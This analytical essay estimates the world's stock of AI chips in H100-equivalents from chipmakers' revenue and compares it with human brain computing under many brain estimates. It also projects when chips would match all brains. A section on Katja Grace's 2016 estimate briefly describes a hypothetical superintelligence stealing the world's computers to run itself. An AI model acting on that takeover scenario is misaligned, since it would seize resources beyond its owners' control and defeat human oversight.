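A chip's specification gives its speed, so the hard part of estimating the world's digital computing is counting the chips. Chipmakers seldom disclose how many they have sold, but most report revenue, which Epoch AI uses to estimate the number. It splits a company's chip revenue between chip models, divides each model's share by its average price to get a number of chips, and multiplies that by the operations each chip can do per second.

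### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates "compute", which is mostly AI chips, from networking equipment. Compute brought in $38.9 billion in the fiscal year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the following year, and $111.0 billion in the first nine months of the year after that. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest between chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors.

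In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation of chips that followed the H100. Epoch AI's average price for the main Blackwell chip of the time, the B200, is about $37,000, and each B200 has about 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100. So:

- $11 billion / $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips
- 297,000 × 2.53 ≈ 750,000 H100e
- 750,000 × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second

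Nvidia's quarter ran from late October to late January, so about two-thirds of those chips, or 198,000, belong to the last three months of 2024. The data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* give a figure of 201,198 for those months. The short calculation comes within 2 per cent of that figure, although the full model uses a range of prices instead of a single one.

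The price per chip is the weakest input. Most Blackwell chips go into racks of 72, and analysts' estimates of a rack's price range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. Part of that covers networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and part may go to other companies that supply components. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 or $40,000. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 and admits that its width is "somewhat unprincipled". At those prices, $11 billion buys between 262,000 and 333,000 chips.

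Huang later said that Nvidia had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and six million Blackwells through October 2025, excluding China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package as separate chips, so the usual count would be three million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is a little too high for Hopper and about 15 per cent too low for Blackwell. The model may assign some revenue to the wrong generation, or its Blackwell prices may be too high.

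The gap is smaller in H100e. Huang's figures come to about 11.6 million and Epoch AI's to about 10.7 million, 7 per cent less. That is a good result for a method that starts from company accounts, but only the Blackwell comparison is a fair test, because Epoch AI had already used Huang's disclosure to adjust its Hopper prices.

### The other chipmakers

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said custom chips make up 65 to 70 per cent of that, or $8 to $8.5 billion. The other large customer, Meta, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to the cost of making the chip. A TPUv7, for instance, costs around $5,000 to make,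 and Google probably pays about $12,000 for it.

Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon was too high. In January 2026 it put the number of Trainium2 chips, Amazon's main AI chip, at 2.5 million, based largely on the size of two data-centre sites and a guess at what share of the chips they held. A note in the data described Epoch AI as "relatively confident" that the number was above two million. In February Amazon told investors that it had 1.4 million. Because a Trainium2 has only about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, the mistake added about 0.7 million H100e, less than 5 per cent of the world total. It is still a reason to treat the confidence ranges for less transparent companies with some suspicion.

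Epoch AI relies on outside estimates of Huawei's chip production, which differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department expected Huawei to make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Epoch AI favors the higher estimate, but even that puts Huawei's 2025 output at only 530,000 H100e.

The count also leaves out some AI chips, including Intel's, those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and those of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI thinks these chips probably make up less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, but it says its research on most of these companies is limited.

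### The world total

The first three rows of this table are sums of quarterly estimates that Epoch AI produced in January 2026. The last row is from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, published in May 2026.

| End of year | H100e sold so far | Operations per second on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million | 6 × 10^20 |
| 2023 | 1.6 million | 3 × 10^21 |
| 2024 | 6.9 million | 1.4 × 10^22 |
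| 2025 | about 20 million | 4 × 10^22 |

The early totals are slightly low, because the data for Nvidia start in 2022 and those for Amazon, AMD and Huawei only in 2024.

Epoch AI first announced a total of more than 15 million H100e on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That total included Nvidia's sales only up to 26 October, which helps explain why it is lower than the 20 million for the end of 2025. Chipmakers sold about four million H100e in the last quarter of 2025.

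A reasonable guess for the total in the autumn of 2026 is about 40 million H100e, extrapolated from 20 million at the end of 2025, a figure that rests on much firmer data. In October Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Four million H100e were added in the last quarter of 2025, so at that rate another 19 million would have been added in the first nine months of 2026, for a total of about 39 million by the end of September. If sales had instead stayed at four million a quarter, the total would be 32 million. That is almost certainly too low, since Broadcom alone shipped two million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Growth may have slowed a little, but the sign of this that Epoch AI sees isn't statistically significant.

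Most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the middle estimate. A range that wide around the 2025 total would run from 13 to 30 million H100e. The range for the total may be narrower, because independent errors for different chips should partly cancel. But an error that affects many chips at once, such as a wrong estimate of how much of Nvidia's revenue comes from complete servers, would not cancel.

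Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that their owners have retired, but this has little effect on the total. AI chips probably last three to six years, and most of the stock is newer than that. If owners had scrapped every chip sold before 2024, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by only 1.6 million H100e, or 8 per cent.

### Installed chips and busy chips

A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Nvidia can also book a sale before the cloud company receives anything, for example when the chip goes first to a firm that builds servers. Epoch AI therefore estimates the running stock from sales some months earlier. It estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is one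 quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

A running chip also does far less arithmetic than its specified peak. Engineers measure this as utilisation, which is achieved throughput divided by peak throughput. Supercomputers reach high utilisation on their standard benchmark. Frontier, the fastest in the world in 2023, achieved 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second out of a theoretical 1.7 × 10^18, or about 70 per cent, by the figures in The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*.

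Training a large language model efficiently is harder, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. In a 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, Google researchers reported a utilisation of 46 per cent and calculated that OpenAI had reached 21 per cent with GPT-3. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3 in 2024. These are percentages of the peak for 16-bit arithmetic. The H100e is defined by the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, so a chip running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak does only 20 per cent of the operations that its H100e rating implies.

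Utilisation can be much lower during inference, when a finished model is answering users, because the chip is limited by how fast it can read from memory. To produce each token (a unit of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word), the chip has to read the model's stored numbers, or weights. Suppose that each weight takes up one byte, and that the chip does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can read about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it can do about 6.7 × 10^12 operations per second, a third of 1 per cent of its peak.

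The solution is to answer many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. In this simple example, keeping the arithmetic units fully busy takes about 300 simultaneous users. Real systems also have to read other data, including a separate record of each user's conversation, so answering many users at once helps less than the example suggests. A company that serves the public also needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some of them are mostly idle in the middle of the night.

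Researchers have therefore begun to look for better measures than peak FLOP/s. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li compares chips using an index that covers their arithmetic, their memory and how they communicate with one another. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So although counting in H100e overstates the work that chips do at any moment, it can understate how fast that work is growing.

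If 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 and achieved 20 to 45 per cent of their rated speed, they did as much arithmetic as 2.4 to 7.2 million H100s at full speed. That is roughly 5 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^22 operations per second, between an eighth and a third of the 4 × 10^22 rated capacity of the chips companies had bought. Even this estimate is probably too high, since it treats every running chip as if it were training a large model.

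### Phones, computers, consoles and servers

Epoch AI thinks the consumer devices it leaves out matter little for AI, even taken together. One of its reasons is that Nvidia's data-centre business alone received about $200 billion of the roughly $800 billion in worldwide chip revenue in 2025, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys far more AI capacity than a dollar spent on general-purpose processors.

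An estimate can fairly safely leave out ordinary servers and supercomputers. In 2023 The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, made a rough tally in 64-bit operations, the high-precision kind that scientists use. It put the 500 fastest supercomputers at 5.2 × 10^18 per second in total, and the existing public cloud at no more than about 2.5 × 10^19. The cloud figure assumes 30 million servers, which the newsletter calls a "wild guess". The 550,000 H100s that Nvidia expected to ship that year would add 1.4 × 10^19.

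At the lower precision that AI programs use, the new H100s could do about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, compared with less than 5 × 10^19 for everything already installed. The H100 figure is on the high side because the chip's specification assumes a shortcut that skips half of the numbers. The stock of AI chips has grown more than tenfold since the end of 2023, so including ordinary servers would now add a few per cent at most.

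A reader of the newsletter replied that China's industry ministry had just claimed 1.97 × 10^20 operations per second for China alone, several times the newsletter's total for all the world's supercomputers and public clouds. The ministry may well have been counting less precise operations, but the report the reader quoted doesn't give the number format.

Many recent phones have a small AI processor rated at 10^13 8-bit operations per second or more. A billion of these phones would add 10^22 operations per second, a quarter of the AI chip total at the end of 2025. The processors are idle nearly all the time, and *The Chip Letter* left out consumer devices because pooling them would be too difficult and "their users may have other ideas". Phones would still count towards the "total digital" compute in Musk's second post.

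The best-known attempt to estimate the world's total computing capacity is a 2011 paper in *Science* by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*. They tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, and estimated computing capacity by multiplying the number of devices of each kind by their performance. They found that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007. Personal computers made up about two-thirds of that capacity, games consoles a quarter, and phones and pocket organisers 6 per cent. Hilbert and López put graphics processors, the forerunners of today's AI chips, in a separate category.

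They also wrote that the computers' combined instructions per second were in the same "ballpark" as the maximum number of nerve impulses per second in one human brain, which they put at 10^17. The computers' total was 64 times that figure. But 10^17 is a hundred times Carlsmith's high estimate for signals crossing synapses, and an instruction is not the same as a nerve impulse. If an instruction counts as one operation and a brain does 10^15 operations per second, the computers of 2007 matched about 6,400 brains.

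About 3,200 H100s are rated to perform as many operations per second as the number of instructions all the world's general-purpose computers combined could perform per second in 2007. This comparison overstates the H100s' relative power, because a typical PC instruction works with longer numbers and can do more varied things than an 8-bit multiplication. Even so, a single large data centre now holds far more than 3,200 H100s.

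### Who uses the AI chips

Five companies built most of the best-known AI models of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity each was using at the end of that year for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
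| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold overall. A second method, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e. The estimate for Anthropic is less certain, because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its closest rival, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts.

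The middle estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 per cent of the running stock if installation takes one quarter and 51 per cent if it takes two. Epoch AI thinks the five probably had less than half of the total. That seems right, though not by a wide margin if new chips were slow to come online.

Most companies that use the chips rent them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Google owned about a quarter of the world's capacity, but about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay for Google's own models.

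Much of the remainder goes to recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and adverts each person sees. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from the middle of that year suggest it split its computing about evenly between recommender systems and frontier AI. The two are not sharply distinct. Epoch AI points out that the system behind an Instagram feed is a large transformer, the same type of neural network as a language model. Other likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies running models that anyone can download, and researchers in biology and robotics, but nobody has a full breakdown.

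The digital-to-biological ratio counts a chip's computing the same whether it picks adverts or proves theorems. When people compare AI with human thought, they have in mind a fairly small part of the stock. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so around 0.9 million H100e were serving its roughly one billion users at the end of the year. That is between 5 and 7 per cent of the AI capacity then running in the world.

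OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's AI computing is probably rising. They have been adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies began with a fifth of the total and their computing grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years.

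## What the ratio comes to today

At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had about half of 1 per cent of the computing capacity of its people, if a brain does 10^15 operations per second:

- chips: 20 million H100e × 2 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^22 operations per second
- brains: 8.2 billion people × 10^15 = 8.2 × 10^24 operations per second
- ratio: 4 × 10^22 / 8.2 × 10^24 ≈ 0.005

The chips were equivalent to 40 million brains, roughly the population of Canada, or one extra brain for every 205 people. When the ratio is this small, it is almost the same as the digital share of total computing, so in Musk's terms 99.5 per cent of the total was still biological.

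The stock for 2026 has to be extrapolated. About 40 million H100e in the autumn gives 8 × 10^22 operations per second, 80 million brain-equivalents and a ratio just under 0.01. Other ways of extrapolating give nearly the same answer. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year for 8-bit computing capacity. If the stock grew at that rate, it reached 41 million H100e by the end of September. In May Epoch AI expected capacity to grow two- to threefold during 2026, because spending was rising by about 70 per cent a year and chips were getting about 30 per cent more cost-effective. That would mean 40 to 60 million H100e by the end of December. Extending the trend in quarterly sales to the same date gives about 49 million and a ratio of 0.012.

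All of these extrapolations start from Epoch AI's total for 2025, so an error in that total would affect them all. They could also miss a jump in the last few months from sales of Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

The ratio also varies widely between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If those shares held for the stock at the end of 2025, the United States had 29 million brain-equivalents for about 340 million people, a ratio of 0.08. China had 4 million for 1.4 billion people, or 0.003, and the rest of the world had about 0.001. These ratios are based on where the chips are located, though people in other countries can use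 them.

### Other values for the brain

The next table repeats the calculation with brain values taken from the published estimates.

| Operations per second per brain | Where the value comes from | Brain-equivalents, end of 2025 | Ratio, end of 2025 | Ratio, autumn 2026 (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | low end of Carlsmith's range | 4 billion | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10^15 | central value | 40 million | 0.005 | 0.01 |
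| 10^17 | high end of Carlsmith's range | 400,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| 10^18 | Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network | 40,000 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

The lowest value implies that the world's AI chips had nominally caught up with the computing power of all human brains by the end of 2025, while the highest implies that they matched only the brains of one small town. Byrnes thinks 10^14 is a very conservative upper bound for a brain, which would put the 2025 ratio at 0.05 or more. At 10^21, which Carlsmith thinks is very probably more than enough, all the chips together would match the brains of 40 people.

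Based on Carlsmith's probabilities, the true ratio for 2025 is more likely to be above 0.005 than below it, though it could be far below.

### Other values for the chips

Changing the chip figures makes much less difference. This table keeps the brain at 10^15 and varies what counts as the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

| What is counted | Equivalent number of H100s at full speed | Ratio |
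|---|---|---|
| All chips sold, high estimate | 30 million | 0.007 |
| All chips sold, middle estimate | 20 million | 0.005 |
| All chips sold, low estimate | 13 million | 0.003 |
| Running chips, at rated speed | 12–16 million | 0.003–0.004 |
| Running chips, at 20 to 45 per cent of rated speed | 2.4–7.2 million | 0.0006–0.0018 |

The highest ratio here is about 12 times the lowest, while the ratio varies by a factor of 100,000 across the brain values in the earlier table.

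Even exact sales data from Nvidia, Google and everyone else would therefore hardly make the ratio more certain. If the brain figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction and the stock by a factor of 1.5, the errors are 2 and 0.18 orders of magnitude. If they are independent, they combine to √(2² + 0.18²) ≈ 2.01. The uncertainty in the stock thus widens the range from a factor of 100 either way to a factor of about 102.

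Utilisation affects the ratio more than error in the estimated stock of chips does, and it is hardest to estimate for chips that answer users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how racks of 72 Nvidia chips run Kimi K2.6, a language model that anyone can download. A chip first processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer token by token, mostly waiting for data from memory. A rack can process new prompts while it writes answers to earlier ones.

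Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of an earlier version of Kimi. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck, and 30 per cent of their peak memory speed when memory was. So 65 per cent is a reasonable ceiling for this kind of work. If all 16 million H100e that may have been running at the end of 2025 had reached it, the ratio would have been 0.0025, half the value on paper. In a very pessimistic case, with only 12 million running at an average of 5 per cent, the ratio would have been 0.00015, about 33 times lower than the central case. Raising the estimate for the brain from 10^15 to 10^17 lowers the ratio even more, by a factor of 100.

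The bottom row of the table is fairer for comparing how much work chips and brains actually do, because Carlsmith's brain figures use average firing rates. On that basis, the chips of 2025 did as much work as 5 to 14 million brains, and the headline ratio of 0.005 is three to eight times too high.

### Grace's estimate from 2016

In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Katja Grace (2016) did much the same calculation for AI Impacts. In a common story about AI takeover, a superintelligence steals most of the world's computers and runs its own software on them. Grace estimated how many human-like minds that would add if the software were as efficient as a brain.

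She put the world's computing hardware, of every kind, at 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The brain estimates she had collected ran from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. (The caption of her chart labels the larger hardware figure "low" and the smaller one "high", which looks like a slip.) Dividing one by the other gives:

- 7 million to 50 million brains with the smallest brain figure
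- 200 to 1,500 brains with the median
- less than a thousandth of one brain with the largest

Grace put the top of this range at less than a hundred million extra brains, or 1 per cent of the world's population, and "probably a whole lot less". At the median, she wrote, the thief would get about a hundred or a thousand. A company such as Facebook could hire about that many people for a few hundred million dollars a year in wages. She thought the extra brains "would really be something", but would not dwarf everything else going on in the world.

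She also projected that if the world's hardware grew by 25 per cent a year, in the most plausible cases it would still not match the human population after fifty years. She advised against trusting a projection that long, and it has already proved too low. Growth of 25 per cent a year would have multiplied the hardware by about eight by the end of 2025, but by then AI chips alone had 27 to 200 times the capacity she had estimated for all the world's computers. Counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones would halve those multiples.

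Most of the difference between Grace's answer and 40 million comes from using a different estimate for the brain. Going from her few hundred or thousand brains to 40 million takes a factor of 1,000 from replacing her median of 10^18 with 10^15, and a factor of 27 to 200 from better and more numerous chips. With her median, the chips of 2025 equal only 40,000 brains, while with 10^15 the hardware of 2016 already equaled 200,000 to 1.5 million.

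Grace also had to imagine the software. She wrote that nobody had any idea how to raise the efficiency of turning hardware into general AI "above zero". Now that language models do a good deal of general work, people can directly measure what a chip produces.

### Starting from the world's energy

Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, gets to the number of brain-equivalents without counting any chips. The name comes from the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 proposed ranking civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much as reaches its planet from its star, around 10^16 watts. Type II uses the whole output of the star, and Type III that of a galaxy. Sharma asks how much computing each type could support, and starts with two equations:

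C = f × P × η

N = C / C_brain

C is the civilisation's computing in operations per second, and N is the number of brain-equivalents. The other terms are:

- **P**, the total power the civilisation uses. For humanity in 2024 this was about 2 × 10^13 watts, counting all forms of energy.
- **f**, the fraction of that power that goes to computing. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 4.7 × 10^10 watts, which makes f about 0.24 per cent.
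- **η** (eta), the number of operations per joule of energy. Sharma uses 10^12 for 2026. Nvidia's B200 has a peak of about four times that in 16-bit arithmetic, and the lower figure allows for memory, data movement, cooling and idle time.
- **C_brain**, the operations per second of one brain. Sharma uses 10^16, in the middle of a range from 10^15 to 10^17.

Applying this to the present takes two more terms. Some of a data centre's electricity goes to cooling and power conversion, so Sharma divides by 1.3, a typical ratio of the building's total power to the power that reaches the computers. And most data centres spend much of their time on video, payments and office software, so Sharma multiplies by φ (phi), the share of computing that is AI. No one knows φ well, and Sharma allows anything from 5 to 30 per cent. The result for 2024 is:

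C = (4.7 × 10^10 / 1.3) × φ × 10^12 ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s

At 10^16 per brain, this is 180,000 to 1.1 million brain-equivalents. Sharma rounds it to about a million and compares it with the population of a major metropolitan area. Dividing by the world's 8.1 billion people gives the digital-to-biological ratio, 0.00002 to 0.00013 brain-equivalents per person.

Sharma puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction. Two orders of magnitude around a million gives a range of 10,000 to 100 million, which includes even the 40 million calculated from sales for the end of 2025. Sharma also writes that Earth already supplies "tens of millions" of brain-equivalents, but this doesn't follow from the calculation for 2024. The closest figure in the paper is 20 million, which assumes that the world uses 1 per cent of its energy on AI. That amount of energy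 is four times what all data centres used for all purposes in 2024.

If the world spent all its present energy on running today's chips, the same equations give a limit of 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. At 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, that is equivalent to 2 billion brains, a quarter of the human population. At 10^15, it is equivalent to 20 billion, more than twice the population. Whether all that energy would be enough to match humanity therefore depends on the estimate used for the brain.

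### Checking the energy estimate against chip sales

According to the sales data, the world's stock of AI chips grew from 1.6 million to 6.9 million H100e during 2024. If the stock averaged about 4 million over the year and the chips ran at 20 to 45 per cent of their rated speed, they performed 1.6 × 10^21 to 3.6 × 10^21 operations per second. This overlaps the lower part of Sharma's range. The rated capacity at the end of the year, 1.4 × 10^22, is a little above the top of that range.

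OpenAI's disclosures provide a separate check on φ. Its data centres had 0.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI converts to around 400,000 H100e, or 1.5 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, 4 million H100e would need 6 gigawatts, about 13 per cent of the 47 gigawatts that all data centres used on average. That is within Sharma's range of 5 to 30 per cent and would be a better guess for φ than the whole range.

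Sharma's efficiency figure of 10^12 operations per joule is somewhat too high for 2024, because it is a 2026 value applied to 2024's electricity, and chips became more efficient in between. An H100e that needs 1.5 kilowatts is rated at 1.3 × 10^12 operations per joule, or 1.7 × 10^12 without the building's overhead. At 20 to 45 per cent of rated speed, it achieves 3 × 10^11 to 8 × 10^11. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100e, and the same calculation gives 5 × 10^11 to just over 10^12.

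The energy estimate has also gone out of date quickly. Sharma's highest value of φ implies about 11 gigawatts for AI computers in 2024. In January 2026, Epoch AI announced a figure of 15 million H100e, which already needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder.

Sharma's estimate of a million brain-equivalents is compatible with the 40 million estimated from sales. Sharma uses 10^16 for the brain instead of 10^15, which accounts for a factor of ten. The rest of the difference arises because the sales estimate is for a later date and counts what chips could do at full speed instead of what they achieve.

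### Which agreements are independent

The match between the two chip totals is evidence for both. Sharma starts from the International Energy Agency's electricity statistics, and Epoch AI mostly from company revenue, so a mistake about the price of a Blackwell chip would not affect Sharma's result. But both rely on manufacturers' specifications to convert hardware into operations. Uncertainty about φ alone also lets Sharma's total vary sixfold, which makes a match more likely even if the estimates are wrong.

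Agreement between the ratios themselves can be misleading. With 10^15 for the brain, Sharma's chips come to 1.8 to 11 million brain-equivalents in 2024, and the sales data give about 14 million for the end of that year. It would be easy to conclude that two separate methods had found AI to be worth roughly ten million people. But anyone who divides both chip totals by the same brain figure and the same population will find that these cancel in the comparison:

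R₁ / R₂ = C₁ / C₂

The two ratios would agree just as well if the right figure for the brain were 10^13 or 10^21. The comparison tests only the chip count, which is not the main problem with the estimate.

Sharma's 10^16 is within a factor of ten of Carlsmith's 10^15, but this adds little support for either figure. Sharma takes the figure from reviews that count events at synapses as operations, much as Carlsmith's main method does, and both start from the same range for the number of synapses. If counting synaptic events is the wrong way to measure what a brain does, both figures are wrong.

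A different weakness of Grace's median is that it combines answers to different questions. Her highest figure, 10^25, is the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for simulating the chemistry inside cells, while her lowest is close to a plain count of signals. The median therefore depends on how many people happened to answer each question, and two more papers on detailed simulation could raise it even if nobody had learned anything new about brains.

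The most useful independent check on the brain estimate uses programs that do part of a brain's job. Carlsmith compares an image classifier with the visual cortex, rather than starting from a count of signals. His middle guesses give 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or a ratio of 0.0005 to 0.005 at the end of 2025. His more generous and more conservative guesses widen the range to 0.00002 to 0.5.

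## What chip output and population trends imply

The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, while the human population grows by less than 1 per cent a year. If both trends continue, a ratio of 0.005 today will reach one in about five years.

### How fast capacity is growing

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 per cent range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). In October it published a lower growth rate for the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubling every nine months.

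Both figures describe growth in sales rather than in the total stock of chips. Epoch AI got the first by fitting a line to the capacity sold each quarter, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The figures differ mainly because the January trend includes 2023, when demand for the H100 surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and quarterly sales grew at about sixfold a year. The October trend excludes that year, so its lower figure is a better guide to the next few years. It is also closer to the longer record for Nvidia alone, whose chips' total computing power has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, by another Epoch AI estimate.

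The ratio depends on the stock, which can grow faster or slower than sales:

growth factor of the stock = 1 + (this year's additions / last year's stock)

In 2025 chipmakers added about 13 million H100e to a stock of 6.9 million, so the stock grew by a factor of 1 + 13/6.9, or 2.9. The year before, they added 5.3 million to only 1.6 million, a factor of 4.3. The stock grows this fast during a sales boom because the old stock is small compared with the new chips. If sales then settle into steady growth, the stock's growth rate gradually falls to match. That has now more or less happened, because the 49 million H100e projected for the end of 2026 is about 2.5 times the 20 million of a year earlier, which is close to the growth in sales.

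If chip sales stopped growing, the growth rates of sales and the stock would diverge again. At four million H100e a quarter, the level of late 2025, the stock would still grow from 20 million to 36 million in the first year, 52 million in the second and 68 million in the third, or by 80, 44 and 31 per cent. So the ratio can keep rising for years after chip sales level off, but by a smaller percentage each year.

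*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) suggests that the stock is growing faster than this. It puts the capacity of more than 60 very large data centres at about 12 million H100e in July, or roughly 27 per cent of the AI computing deployed worldwide. This implies a total of about 44 million, whereas the 2.5-fold trend gives about 34 million by the end of that month and tripling gives 38 million. But some of these data centres are still under construction, and if the 12 million includes unfinished buildings, 44 million is too high.

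### Why population hardly matters

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. It projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slow decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. This is still the current edition, according to the UN *Population Division* website.

Some economists expect world population to peak earlier and at a lower level. An August 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They think global fertility may already have fallen below the level that keeps a population constant.

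This disagreement makes little difference to the ratio. If the population jumped from 8.2 to 10.3 billion tomorrow, the ratio would fall by a fifth, and the total computing capacity of chips, tripling every year, would make up the loss in two and a half months. After a jump to 9 billion, it would take one month. Even if half of humanity disappeared, chips would match the computing capacity of the remaining brains less than eight months sooner.

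### The crossing date

The crossing date is the date at which the ratio reaches one. If the ratio is R today and grows by a factor of g every year, then after t years it is R × g^t. Setting this equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(1/R) / ln(g)

Strictly, g is the growth factor of the chips divided by that of the population. If chips triple while the population grows by 1 per cent, g is 3/1.01, or 2.97, so ignoring population growth makes little difference.

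At the end of 2025 R was 0.005, so 1/R is 200 and its natural logarithm is 5.30. If the ratio triples every year, t = 5.30/1.10, or 4.8 years, which puts the crossing date in late 2030. If it grows 2.5-fold every year, t = 5.30/0.92, or 5.8 years, which puts it in late 2031. Both dates are close to Musk's date of about 2031 for AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence, although he was forecasting intelligence, not computing capacity.

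The next table does the same for other estimates of the brain.

| Operations per second per brain | Ratio, end of 2025 | Crossing date, tripling every year | Crossing date, growing 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.5 | summer 2026 | autumn 2026 |
| 10^14 | 0.05 | autumn 2028 | spring 2029 |
| 10^15 | 0.005 | late 2030 | late 2031 |
| 10^17 | 0.00005 | start of 2035 | late 2036 |
| 10^18 | 0.000005 | early 2037 | spring 2039 |
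| 10^21 | 0.000000005 | 2043 | late 2046 |

The ratio for 2025 varies by a factor of 100 million across these rows, but the dates when chips match brains are only 17 to 20 years apart. If the ratio grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by ln(10)/ln(g) years, which is 2.1 years for g = 3 and 2.5 years for g = 2.5. A hundredfold error moves it by four or five years.

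Errors in the chip figures affect the crossing date even less. If the true stock differs from Epoch AI's estimate by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the date moves by four or five months. Counting only the work that running chips do, instead of the rated speed of every chip sold, lowers the ratio by a factor of three to eight and delays the crossing by one to two years.

All of this depends on fast growth. If growth slows, the same errors cost much more time:

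| Yearly growth of the ratio | Shift from a tenfold error | Crossing date with 10^15 per brain | Time from a ratio of 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | late 2030 | 4.2 years |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | late 2031 | 5.0 years |
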